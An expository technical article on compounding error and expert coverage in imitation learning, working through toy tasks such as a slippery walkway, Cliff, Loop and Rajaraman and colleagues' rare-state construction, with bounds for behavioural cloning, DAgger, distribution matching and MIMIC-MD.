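# Benchmark environments for testing generalisation failures in imitation learning

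## Imitation learning, expert coverage and the cost of one mistake

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert, such as a person steering a robot arm or a program that already does the task well. The agent trains on recordings of the expert and must then do the task alone. Engineers use this method where showing a task is easier than writing a rule to score it, as in much of robotics and self-driving. Its oldest difficulty is that the recordings contain only the situations the expert encountered. One small mistake can put the agent in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where its training doesn't determine what it does next. Researchers have built small, fully specified tasks to demonstrate this problem, some with only two or three states.

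### A robot on a walkway

Suppose a robot must walk down a walkway with two lanes, a main lane where it starts and a side lane to its left. A wall borders the side lane, and a ditch borders the main lane on the right. At each step, the robot moves forward one square and either stays straight, veers left or veers right. The main lane is slightly slippery, so a robot going straight there has a one in fifty chance of sliding into the side lane. If it veers right from the main lane, it falls into the ditch and can't get out. The robot earns one point for each step that ends on the walkway.

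This task is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (here the main lane, side lane and ditch), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a distribution over start states. "Episodic" means that the task runs for a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, and then restarts. The ditch is an absorbing bad state, meaning that it gives no reward and no action leads out of it.

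A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state and at every time step. The expert is the policy the learner should copy. On the walkway, the expert goes straight in the main lane and veers right in the side lane to return to the main lane, but veering right in the main lane is fatal. A demonstration lists the states and actions from one expert episode, without the rewards. The learner receives N demonstrations.

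The learner should make the imitation gap small, which *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines as the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The expert here earns H points every time, so the gap is the average number of steps the learner's robot spends in the ditch. The gap measures how closely the learner reproduces the expert's results. In general the expert may be bad at the task, in which case a learner can close the gap completely and still do the task badly.

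### What each kind of learner may use

Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Any supervised method can be used, from a lookup table to a large neural network. The learner has only the N recordings, and cannot try an action to see where it leads or ask the expert anything. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) call this the no-interaction setting in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. On the walkway, a cloned policy learns "straight on" for the main lane from any demonstration, but learns "veer right" for the side lane only if some demonstration includes a slip.

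Distribution matching looks for a policy that visits states and actions about as often as the expert does, rather than matching each decision separately. To measure its own frequencies, the learner needs either the transition rules or practice in the environment, but it needs nothing more from the expert after the demonstrations. In the adversarial version, a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's visits from the expert's, and the learner changes its policy until the discriminator can't tell them apart. A practice run that ends in the ditch is easy to identify because no recording has a ditch in it. Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most of order H times the remaining mismatch per step. This bound is weaker than it looks, since a robot that lies in the ditch for a third of the episode already has a mismatch of about a third. The advantage is that the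 quantity the learner minimises now reflects the long-term consequences of a mistake.

Interactive imitation learning lets the learner query the expert during training. The best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first clones the expert from ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the cloned policy, asks the expert for the correct action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset, retrains on all the data, and repeats. Over successive rounds, the dataset gains more of the states the learner actually reaches. The expert must be available throughout this process, so a human expert may have to give steering corrections while the learned policy drives a car.

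DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that a policy with error rate e on the states it visits has a gap of at most uHe. Where the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to the horizon. On the walkway, not even the expert can climb out of the ditch, so u is H and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

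### Two kinds of gap in the data

Demonstrations can lack a state for two reasons, and most disagreements about what a benchmark task proves are about which reason applies.

At step 7, for example, the expert is in the side lane in about 2% of episodes. The chance that no demonstration shows it there is about two in three with 20 demonstrations and about 2% with 200. If none does, the side lane is an unseen state at step 7, meaning that the expert can reach it at that step but it does not occur there in the demonstrations. The missing mass is the probability that the expert, at a given step, is in a state absent from the data. It shrinks towards zero as the number of demonstrations, N, grows, so collecting more of them can fully solve this problem.

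The ditch, by contrast, is an off-support state. This expert never enters it, so the data will lack it whether there are 20 demonstrations or 20 million. The missing mass counts only states the expert visits, so it can fall to zero while the learner still has no data on the ditch. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) defines the states a teacher visits as a subset of all states, because a good solution may never require the others.

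A learner can sometimes recover from an off-support state. If the ditch had a ramp at one end, a DAgger learner that fell in could ask the expert how to get out. Without a ramp, no action in the ditch helps, so the only useful thing to learn is how to avoid falling in. The demonstrations are the same in both versions.

### Coverage as a ratio

Expert coverage is the assumption that the expert's data include, often enough, the states the learner will meet. To make it exact, let p(s) be the probability that the learner is in state s at a given step, and q(s) the same probability for the expert. Coverage holds with constant C if, at every step and for every state,

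p(s) / q(s) ≤ C.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) use the assumption to bound the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. If no state is more than C times as common for the learner as for the expert, a learner that errs at rate e on the expert's states errs at a rate of at most Ce on its own. Each error widens the gap by at most u, so over H steps the gap is at most CuHe. A learner that spends half its time in the side lane, where the expert spends 2%, has C = 25. That is large, but because it is finite, more accurate cloning can still make the gap small.

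If the learner veers right from the main lane with any probability above zero, then p(s) is positive and q(s) is zero for the ditch, so the ratio is infinite. This is true whether the chance of falling is one in ten or one in a billion. With C infinite, the coverage bound guarantees nothing, which leaves only the worst-case bound, H²e, which the next calculation explains.

Researchers disagree about how often coverage holds in practice. Spencer and colleagues speculate that a finite ratio is fairly common in real applications because demonstrators wander enough to visit every state occasionally. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, consider a stronger condition, in which the ratio must be finite for every possible policy and every state-action pair, and call it rare. As written, this condition fails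 for any expert who always takes the same action in a given state, since some other policy would take a different one. Evidence from robots suggests that even Spencer and colleagues' weaker condition is uncommon. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), expert demonstrations rarely cover the states that a deployed policy encounters, including unexpected failures and recoveries.

### The sum

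For the arithmetic, dry the floor, so that the expert walks the main lane every time. Let the learner veer into the ditch with probability e at each step, as long as it is still on the walkway. It makes its first mistake at step t if it has survived t − 1 steps and then errs, which has probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). It then loses the points for that step and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up over t gives the expected loss, as Rajaraman and colleagues set it out:

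He + (H − 1)e(1 − e) + (H − 2)e(1 − e)² + … + e(1 − e)^(H−1).

While He is small the powers of (1 − e) are all close to 1, and the sum is close to e(H + (H − 1) + … + 1), which is eH(H + 1)/2, or about half of H²e. One factor of H comes from the number of chances to err and the other from the length of what each error ruins. As He grows, the robot has usually fallen already and further chances to fall stop mattering, so the loss levels off and never exceeds H. Summing exactly gives H − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. With e = 0.01:

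| Horizon H | Expected loss | Share of the expert's reward | H²e | Loss if each error cost only one step (He) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 5% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 37% | 100 | 1 |

The episode is ten times as long, but the loss is about seventy times as large. This is compounding error, in which the gap between the learner and the expert grows faster than the horizon. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved the quadratic bound on this gap.

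The sum takes e as given, but if e were lower for longer tasks, the quadratic growth could disappear. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that it often does. The proof assumes that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's (realizability), that the expert is deterministic, and that one rule serves for all time steps. Under these assumptions, cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective, has a gap that grows only linearly with H for a fixed number of demonstrations. The walkway example makes this plausible, because a demonstration of 100 steps illustrates "main lane, straight on" 100 times. If the learner must learn a separate rule for every step, the second factor of H returns, and Rajaraman and colleagues construct a task on which no learner that doesn't know the transition rules can avoid it.

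Their result also called into question the case for interactive methods, whose main advantage had been thought to be that their error grows more slowly with the horizon. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different benefit. A learner that can question the expert about the states it reaches itself only needs a model that can represent the expert's value function, meaning the reward to expect after each action, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy.

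### Why a held-out test misses the loss

The usual test in supervised learning is to hold out some demonstrations and count how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. On the walkway, this error rate is 1% for both H = 10 and H = 100, though the robot loses 5% of its reward when H = 10 and 37% when H = 100. After each wrong action, the test moves on to the next recorded state, where the robot is still in the main lane, so it never includes a state in the ditch.

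Averaging errors over time steps also hides when they happen. Suppose a learner always veers right at step 1 but would make no other mistakes. With H = 100, its held-out error is still one in a hundred, but it loses all 100 points, which is exactly the H²e bound.

Something similar happens with real systems. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two driving models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison in simulation with more towns and more kinds of traffic violation, and found an even weaker correlation between prediction error and driving quality. Driving also has long horizons. Kieto (2026) notes in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* that at 20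 decisions a second, one minute of driving takes 1,200 decisions. With H = 1,200 in the sum, an error rate of one in a thousand loses 42% of the reward. Mistakes are usually less serious on a road than on the walkway, because a driver can correct most steering errors. Kieto's own cloned policy drove a simulated car for hours without a collision, though there was no other traffic.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a robot arm and compared their error on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its rest position. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the operator moved, and a policy that copies the pause receives the same image at the next step, so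 it pauses again. The held-out demonstrations could not include this failure because the operator always moved the arm. In matched runs of this policy, removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

Cowling scored some policies over longer stretches of action than others, which explains part of the reversed ranking. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same length and had almost the same held-out error, 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the success rates were 71% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which the arm never moved, a situation the held-out test didn't cover.

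Running the policy exposes compounding error only on tasks where the learner makes mistakes and they badly hurt its performance. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations each. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the clone matched the expert's 500 points exactly, and on nearly all the others it came within the expert's own margin of error. They judged these benchmarks too easy to show the problem and called for tasks designed for imitation learning, whose difficulty experimenters can increase.

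## Cliff and Loop: two small tasks in which one error is costly

Ross and Bagnell constructed a small task on which a cloned policy can do as badly as their quadratic bound allows. The task is deterministic, with three states and two actions. Every episode starts in state s0. One action leads to s1, where the agent earns a point per step, and the other leads to s2, where it earns nothing. The expert goes to s1 and stays there.

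As on the walkway, errors do the most harm when they all fall on the first step. That step is only one of H, so a learner with an average error rate of e on the expert's states can choose the wrong action there with probability He. If it does, it stays in s2 and loses all H points, so the expected loss is He × H, or H²e. With H = 100 and e = 0.001, the learner chooses one wrong action in a thousand on held-out expert data but loses every point in one episode in ten. Ross and colleagues cite the example to show that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can derive a slower-growing bound from H and e alone.

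### One demonstration solves the task

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning has a gap of zero on this task after a single demonstration. The demonstration contains the right actions for s0 and s1. A learner that copies both goes to s1 and stays there, so it never has to act in s2. To err in s0 with probability He, it would have to ignore the only label it has for that state.

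This objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it limits what the theorem shows. The example proves that a policy with error rate e and gap H²e exists. It doesn't prove that any sensible method would produce that policy, or establish how many demonstrations a learner needs. To show that imitation itself is hard, a task must make every learner fail. Rajaraman and colleagues construct a different task that does this, in which some states are always missing from the data.

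The example still matters for learners whose error rate stays above zero however much data they have. This can happen when a robot's camera misses something the expert can see, or when the model is too simple to represent the expert's policy. A table with three rows has neither problem, so an experimenter has to add errors deliberately on this task.

### The two tasks

Swamy and colleagues use two tasks of this kind to compare methods. Cliff, which they describe as folklore, is a row of safe states. Action a1 moves the agent along the row, and action a2 sends it over the edge into an absorbing bad state, s_x. The agent loses one point for taking a2 and one point for every step it spends in s_x. The expert never takes a2, so it loses nothing, but an agent that falls at the first step loses H points.

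Loop comes from Ross and his co-authors and has the same three-state layout as the 2010 example. The goal is again to spend time in s1. An agent in s2 can get back to s1 in one step, but the expert never enters s2, so no demonstration contains the action that leads back. A learner that enters s2 by mistake may keep choosing the wrong action until the episode ends.

Both s_x and s2 are off-support states. On Cliff, no action the learner picks in s_x changes the loss. On Loop, a learner that picks between the two actions at random leaves s2 after two steps on average, so each slip loses about two points and the quadratic growth disappears. The loss is quadratic only if the learner consistently picks the action that stays in s2. A neural network could easily do this if the same action keeps the learner in place in both s1 and s2, because the network has been trained on that action at every step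 but the first and may extend it to s2.

*Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017), a set of lecture notes, describes a task in which errors persist even though the learner follows the right rule. At each step the learner sees a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons. The first correct press is the digit shown. After that, a 0 means "repeat the previous correct press" and a 1 means "switch". The expert is always right, so it can rely on its own last press. If a learner makes one mistake and then applies the rule correctly to its own last press, it stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

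Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a sequence-prediction task with the same behaviour. If the learner slips at rate e, the expected number of mistakes in H steps is

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(H+1))/(4e) + 1/2.

With e = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to 28.7 mistakes, although the learner slips only once on average. The number of mistakes grows quadratically with H at first and then more slowly, because after many slips the learner is about as likely to be right as wrong.

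### What each kind of matching guarantees

Swamy and colleagues treat imitation as matching moments, which are averages of functions of state and action. The learner doesn't know the reward function, so it tries to match the expert's average on every function that could be the reward, or on every function that could be the value of an action (the total reward expected from that action onwards). A discriminator picks the function on which the learner and the expert differ most. Let m be that difference, averaged over the H steps.

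Reward matching is a form of distribution matching, so the learner must act in the environment during training. If the learner steps off Cliff in s0 with probability m, the discriminator can count the wrong action and all H − 1 following steps in s_x as differences from the expert. The average difference per step is then m, and the gap is mH. Cliff therefore shows that no general guarantee can grow more slowly than the linear bound for distribution matching.

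Other methods, including behavioural cloning, match values on the expert's states and need only the recordings. At each recorded state, the discriminator compares the learner's choice with the expert's. On Cliff this detects the wrong choice in s0 but none of the steps in s_x, which the recordings don't include. The learner can therefore step off with probability mH and still have an average difference of m. It loses H points each time, so the gap is mH². Swamy and colleagues prove that this is also the worst case, up to a constant factor.

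Matching values on the learner's states, as DAgger does, requires both practice and an expert who answers questions. The discriminator compares the learner's choices with the expert's answers. The gap is at most of order muH, where u is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over.

Reward matching has a linear guarantee but requires a harder search. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new state and the expert always takes the right-most branch. A reward-matching learner has to choose among whole paths, whereas the other methods can choose one branch at a time. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths but only 40 branch choices. The guarantee applies once the learner has found a policy with a small mismatch, which may take a very long time.

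### Recoverability

Swamy and colleagues call u the recoverability of the problem. On Loop, suppose the agent takes one wrong action and lands in s2, and the expert then takes over. The expert moves to s1 at the next step, so the agent has lost one point and u = 1, however long the episode. On Cliff, as on the walkway, the expert can't undo a fall. An agent that takes a2 at the first step loses a point at each of the H steps, so u = H.

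For H = 100 and m = 0.001, the guarantees allow the following losses, leaving out constant factors:

| What the learner matches | Guarantee | Cliff (u = 100) | Loop (u = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | mH | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Values on the expert's states | mH² | 10 | 10 |
| Values on the learner's states | muH | 10 | 0.1 |

Querying the expert therefore makes a hundredfold difference on Loop and none on Cliff. The 10-point loss on Cliff can occur if the learner falls at the first step and then acts as the expert would in s_x. The expert's answers then reveal no further disagreement, so the discriminator can use only the choice in s0, as it would with recordings alone.

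Recoverability depends on the expert as well as the layout. An expert on Loop that would stay in s2 if it ever got there would produce the same demonstrations as the original expert, because neither ever enters s2. With this new expert, however, a wrong action would ruin the rest of the episode. Nobody can therefore estimate u from the demonstrations alone.

When u is large, the problem remains even if the learner can ask the expert about any state. Swamy and colleagues prove this with Unicycle, which is essentially the dry walkway reduced to two states. A wrong action in s1 moves the agent permanently to s2, where it has only one action and so can't disagree with the expert. To lose only 1% of the reward, the learner needs an error rate inversely proportional to the task length H, about 2 in 10,000 when H = 100 and 2 in 100,000 when H = 1,000.

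*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* studies tasks in which the expert knows something about the environment that the learner has to work out during the episode, so some early mistakes may be unavoidable. If the learner can eventually infer the missing fact from the history and recover from its early mistakes, methods that practise in the environment can match the expert's average reward per step in the long run. Methods that train only on recordings struggle to do so. On Loop, the learner would lose a point or two from an early mistake of this kind if it then found its way back, but on Cliff it would lose the rest of the episode.

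### Three regimes of covariate shift

Covariate shift is the difference between the states a model was trained on and the states it encounters in use. Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes by how much harm this shift can do. They assume unlimited demonstrations, so the only states missing from the training data are off-support ones, which the demonstrator never visits.

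In the easy regime, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's, so training can drive the error rate to zero. In the hard regime, the class doesn't contain the expert's policy and the expert never visits some states the learner reaches, so the coverage constant C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues hold that quadratic growth is then inevitable unless the learner can keep querying the expert. They call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. Some error is unavoidable there, but C is finite, so the coverage bound CuHe applies to cloning. Their method, ALICE, uses a simulator to estimate which recorded states the learner visits more often than the expert does, and gives those states more weight in training. If the estimate is accurate, this removes the factor C.

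They place the usual benchmarks in the easy regime, mainly because behavioural cloning did so well on the seven control tasks they tried. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers had found that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that cloning recovered the best policy on their simulated robots once it had enough data.

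The averages may hide some failures, though. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the clone's mean score was only 3% below the expert's, but its scores varied about seven times as much. The clone's scores also varied more than the expert's on Hopper and Ant, two other simulated robots that can fall over. Occasional falls would produce this pattern, but means and spreads can't confirm them.

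Cliff and Loop also belong in the easy regime, even though they are meant to show how badly imitation can fail. A small table can store either expert's policy, and one demonstration covers every state the expert visits. Rajaraman and colleagues' objection therefore applies to both. To make either task difficult, an experimenter has to handicap the learner, for example by replacing one action in a hundred with a random one.

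With that handicap, both tasks move to the hard regime, because the expert never visits s2 or s_x, but they need different remedies. On Loop, asking the expert once what to do in s2 is enough. Even that may be unnecessary, since Spencer and colleagues describe another method, FAIL, which uses practice to match the expert's distribution over next states. FAIL requires that the learner can return to that distribution in one step, as it can from s2. Reweighting the demonstrations wouldn't help, because they contain no visits to s2.

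On Cliff, asking the expert doesn't help after a fall. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that if a task branches sharply between high and low reward, even the best actions can be useless after an initial mistake. Their claim that interaction keeps the loss linear holds when the loss counts disagreements with the expert, because each disagreement then adds one point. They also recommend that new benchmarks use the rate of disagreement on the learner's own states as the standard metric. On Cliff, this metric would mislead much as held-out error does on the walkway. A learner that falls at the first of 100 steps and agrees with the expert from then on has a disagreement rate of only 1%.

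A finite C doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes a three-state task in which even the expert sometimes makes the bad choice. In s0, the expert takes the good action 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, and each leads to an absorbing state. The totals given for the task correspond to a reward of +1 per step in the good state and −1 per step in the bad state. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps. A clone that takes the good action 85% of the time is in the bad state 1.5 times as often as the expert, so C is only 1.5. Yet the clone earns 69.3 points to the expert's 79.2, and for a given average error per step, the loss grows with the square of the effective horizon. The recordings include the bad state but no way out of it, because none exists.

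A 90% preference can't be learned from a single demonstration, so this task avoids the defect of the 2010 example. But it doesn't show that cloning does badly on average, because a clone that copies the frequencies in its data has an expected imitation gap of zero. The clone will take the good action 85% of the time after some sets of 20 demonstrations and 95% after others, and its average over many sets is 90%, the same as the expert's.

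## A task in which some states are always missing from the data

In the task that Rajaraman and colleagues designed to make every learner fail, the expert faces many rare states, each with its own correct action. A set of N demonstrations almost always misses some of these states, even though the expert visits them with nonzero probability.

### The construction

The task has |S| states, of which one is an absorbing bad state, b, one is common, and the remaining |S| − 2 are rare. An episode starts in each rare state with probability 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of demonstrations the learner will receive, and otherwise in the common state.

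In every state except b, the expert's action earns one point, and the next state is a new draw from the start distribution. Any other action earns nothing and sends the agent to b. The expert therefore earns H points in every episode and never enters b.

The expert's action is chosen at random in advance, separately for each state and time step, with all actions equally likely. The expert follows these choices in every episode.

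The task works like a sudden-death quiz. In each round, the player gets a question from a fixed set. A correct answer earns a point, and a wrong one ends the game. The learner first watches N games played by someone who knows all the answers. The correct answer to a question changes from round to round, which makes the task harder.

### Why the task has these parts

The construction gives each rare state a probability of 1/(N + 1) because this value maximises the state's contribution to the expected missing mass. If the expert is in a state with probability x at some step, all N demonstrations miss it there with probability (1 − x)^N, so the state adds x(1 − x)^N to the expected missing mass. This amount is small for a common state, which the data will include, and also for an extremely rare one, which the learner will hardly ever meet. With N = 99, a state with a probability of 5% adds 0.0003,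 one with 1% adds 0.0037, and one with 0.1% adds 0.0009.

Redrawing the state at every step gives the learner repeated chances of meeting an unseen state. If the learner kept its first state for the whole episode, it would have only one such chance, and the loss would grow in proportion to H rather than H².

The expert's actions are chosen at random because, on any single fixed task, some policy happens to be right in every state, even without data. With random actions, the demonstrations give no information about the expert's action in an unseen state, so every policy picks the right action there with probability 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

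Drawing the actions separately for each time step matters just as much. If the same rule applied at every step, 99 demonstrations of 100 steps would provide 9,900 draws from the start distribution, which would almost certainly include a state with a probability of 1%. To keep states out of the data, the designer would have to make them about H times rarer, and the gap would then grow only linearly with H. The task therefore doesn't contradict the linear bound of Foster and colleagues, which assumes the same rule at every step.

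The learner must also not know where actions lead. The bad state b makes wrong guesses harmful, but a learner that knew which actions lead to b could identify the expert's action, because it is always the one that avoids b.

### From the missing mass to the lower bound

The common state adds almost nothing to the missing mass as long as it has a large share of the probability. The |S| − 2 rare states together add

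(|S| − 2) × 1/(N + 1) × (1 − 1/(N + 1))^N.

The last factor falls as N grows but never drops below 1/2.718, or about 0.37, where 2.718 is Euler's number. The expected missing mass at each step is therefore at least about 0.37(|S| − 2)/(N + 1).

In an unseen state the learner can only guess, and its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, which is at least one half. Its error rate is therefore of order |S|/N at every step, whatever learning method it uses. As on the walkway, an error loses the reward for the rest of the episode, so the same sum gives a loss of order |S|H²/N until it levels off near H.

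To turn this into a proof, Rajaraman and colleagues look at the first step at which the learner meets an unseen state. On average, the learner loses at least a share 1 − 1/|A| of the steps that remain after that one. Let m be the missing mass. The first unseen state turns up in the first half of the episode with probability at least 1 − (1 − m)^(H/2), and at least H/2 steps then remain. For even H, the gap is at least

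(1 − 1/|A|) × H/2 × [1 − (1 − m)^(H/2)].

When mH is small, the bracket is close to mH/2, so the expression grows as H², and when mH is large, the bracket is close to 1, so the expression grows linearly in H. The gap is therefore at least of order min(H, |S|H²/N).

This gap is an average over all possible random choices of the expert's actions, so every learner has a gap at least that large on at least one task in the family. That task may differ between learners.

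### A worked example

With 20 rare states, N = 99 and two actions, each rare state has a probability of 1% and the common state has 80%. All 99 demonstrations miss a given rare state at a given step with probability 0.99^99, or 0.370. On average, 7.4 of the 20 rare states are missing at each step, and the chance that none is missing is below one in ten thousand.

The missing mass is 20 × 0.01 × 0.370 = 0.074. A learner that copies what it has seen and otherwise picks an action at random errs half the time in unseen states, which makes e = 0.037 per step. Because both the states and the right actions are independent from step to step, the walkway formula H − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^H)/e holds exactly for the average over data sets:

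- For H = 10, the gap is 10 − 26.05 × (1 − 0.686) = 1.8, or 18% of the expert's reward.
- For H = 100, the gap is 100 − 26.05 × (1 − 0.023) = 74.6, or 75% of the expert's reward.

The general lower bound is smaller, about 0.8 points for H = 10 and 24 for H = 100. It grows at the right rate but is two to three times too low, for two main reasons. The proof counts only H/2 lost steps for an early failure, although most early failures lose more. It also leaves out the losses of a learner that guesses right in its first unseen state and fails in a later one.

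It would be wrong to read |S|H²/N as a learning curve. The bound describes a family of tasks in which the rare states become rarer as N grows. If the task stays the same while the data grow, the gap shrinks much faster. The table compares the two cases for H = 100:

| Demonstrations | Gap on the task built for 99 demonstrations | Gap on a task rebuilt for the new number |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 75 | 75 |
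| 200 | 45 | 55 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 999 | 0.02 | 17 |

With ten times the data, the learner has almost solved the original task. States are "always missing" only because the designer knows N in advance and chooses the probabilities to match it. A real problem would behave like the last column if it had situations of every degree of rarity, so that some were always at the edge of what the data cover. Driving may be like this, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

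The construction also fails when N is small. With 10 demonstrations, each of the 20 rare states would need a probability of 1/11, and these probabilities would add up to 1.8. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, noticed this problem in a related task from the same paper as this one, and capped each rare state's probability at an equal share of the total probability of 1. With the same cap here, each of the 20 states has a probability of 5%, and 10 demonstrations leave a missing mass of 0.60.

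### Behavioural cloning is as good as the bound allows

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning matches the lower bound up to a constant factor in every task with a finite number of states and a deterministic expert. The bound is therefore close to the best that any method can achieve.

A clone that copies the recorded action wherever it has one can err only in unseen states. The calculation for a single state shows that each state adds at most 4/(9N) to the missing mass at a given step, so the clone's average error rate on the expert's states is at most 4|S|/(9N). Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound then gives a gap of at most 4|S|H²/(9N). This result holds whatever the clone does in unseen states and however many actions there are.

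The constants in the two bounds leave a wide range: for the example with H = 10, the gap could be anywhere between 0.8 and 9.9, and its true value is 1.8. Together, though, the bounds show that the worst case grows as H², so no method of learning from the same recordings can remove that factor for all tasks of this kind.

The result extends to experts who choose at random, like the one who takes the good action 90% of the time. Here the clone copies the action frequencies in the data. Rajaraman and colleagues bound its loss at order |S|H² log(N)/N by averaging over data sets before comparing rewards. The more obvious method, measuring how far the clone's frequencies are from the expert's, gives a much weaker bound because that distance shrinks only in proportion to √(|A|/N), even in a task with one state.

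The proof replaces the clone with a simpler policy that, in each state, takes the action from the first demonstration that visited it. On average over data sets, this policy earns exactly as much as the clone. It also earns as much as the expert in every episode that stays within the recorded states, because each recorded action is a random draw from the expert's policy. Only episodes that reach an unseen state can therefore add to the average gap between the clone and the expert.

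### Why asking the expert doesn't help

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds even for an interactive learner, which plays N episodes itself and is told the expert's action in every state it reaches.

Suppose the learner reaches a rare state at step 7 and queries the expert. If it takes the expert's action, it moves to a fresh state at step 8 and can query again. If it takes any other action, it falls into b, where the expert's answers are uninformative, and it learns nothing from the rest of the episode. The most informative plan is therefore to follow the expert at every step, which produces exactly the data a demonstration would contain. As a result, N episodes in which the learner can query the expert are no more informative than N demonstrations.

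DAgger and similar methods therefore can't improve on cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with their guarantees, because the recoverability u equals H here, as it does on Cliff. Querying the expert can help a great deal on tasks where it can undo a mistake, as a later example with two kinds of failure state shows.

However, the theorem is stated in terms of episodes, not the number of actions the expert labels. In the worked example, a learner that follows the expert needs to ask for a label only when it meets a state that is new to it at that time step. Over 99 episodes, this happens about 14 times per time step, whereas 99 demonstrations contain 99 labelled actions per time step. The learner ends up with the same knowledge and the same gap, but the expert labels about a seventh as many actions. Interaction is therefore still somewhat useful if the expert's time is the main constraint.

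### What known transition rules change

In robotics, engineers often have an accurate simulator even though they can't write down the reward. Rajaraman and colleagues model this by giving the learner the exact transition rules and start distribution along with the N demonstrations. On the task above, this removes the difficulty completely, because the learner can use the transition rules to check which action avoids b.

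*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar task to show how distribution matching exploits such knowledge. The expert's action always leads to a random state in a top row, and the demonstrations cover only some of that row. In an uncovered state, a cloned policy has nothing to copy. A learner that matches the expert's visits takes the action known to lead back to the top row, because it may then reach states the expert visited. Reset Cliff, a later task, tests this difference experimentally.

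#### Where plain matching goes wrong

A weakness of distribution matching is that it treats the frequencies in the data as exact. Swamy and colleagues demonstrate this with two states, s1 and s2. At the first step, the expert's action leads to either state with equal probability. The agent then stays there for the rest of the episode, earning a point per step in s1 and nothing in s2. Cloning solves this task once the data include the expert's action in both starting states.

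A finite set of demonstrations will rarely split exactly in half, though. With 100 demonstrations, the share that ends in s2 is typically off by about five percentage points. If s2 is over-represented, a matching learner can reproduce the data better by sometimes taking the wrong action, even though the demonstrations show the right one. It then loses nearly H points in each extra episode it spends in s2. The resulting gap is of order H/√N. It grows only linearly with the horizon, but making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, while the |S|H²/N bound on cloning needs only ten times as many for the same reduction.

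#### The MIMIC-MD algorithm

Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD (MD stands for "minimum distance") for problems with known transition rules. It combines the two approaches by copying the expert where it can and matching distributions only for the rest.

1. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. It considers only policies that copy the expert in every state that the first half contains at that time step. Such a policy behaves exactly like the expert until it reaches a state missing from the first half, so only episodes that reach one can cause a loss.
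3. From the second half, it estimates how the expert's episodes continue once they have reached such a state. For each time step, it records how often the expert is then in each state and takes each action. The first half can't supply this estimate, because none of its own episodes contains a state missing from it.
4. Using the transition rules, it calculates the same frequencies for each candidate policy and chooses the policy for which the total difference is smallest.

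For a deterministic expert, the expected gap is at most of order min(H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N). To see where the H^(3/2) comes from, let P be the probability that an expert episode reaches a state missing from the first half of the data. This can happen at any of H steps, each with probability of order |S|/N, so P is at most of order |S|H/N. The second half of the data is used to estimate frequencies that add up to at most P at each step, with a sampling error of order √(|S|P/N) per step. Over H steps the error adds up to H√(|S|P/N), and substituting the bound on P gives |S|H^(3/2)/N. When data are so scarce that this bound exceeds 1, using P = 1 instead gives the other term, H√(|S|/N).

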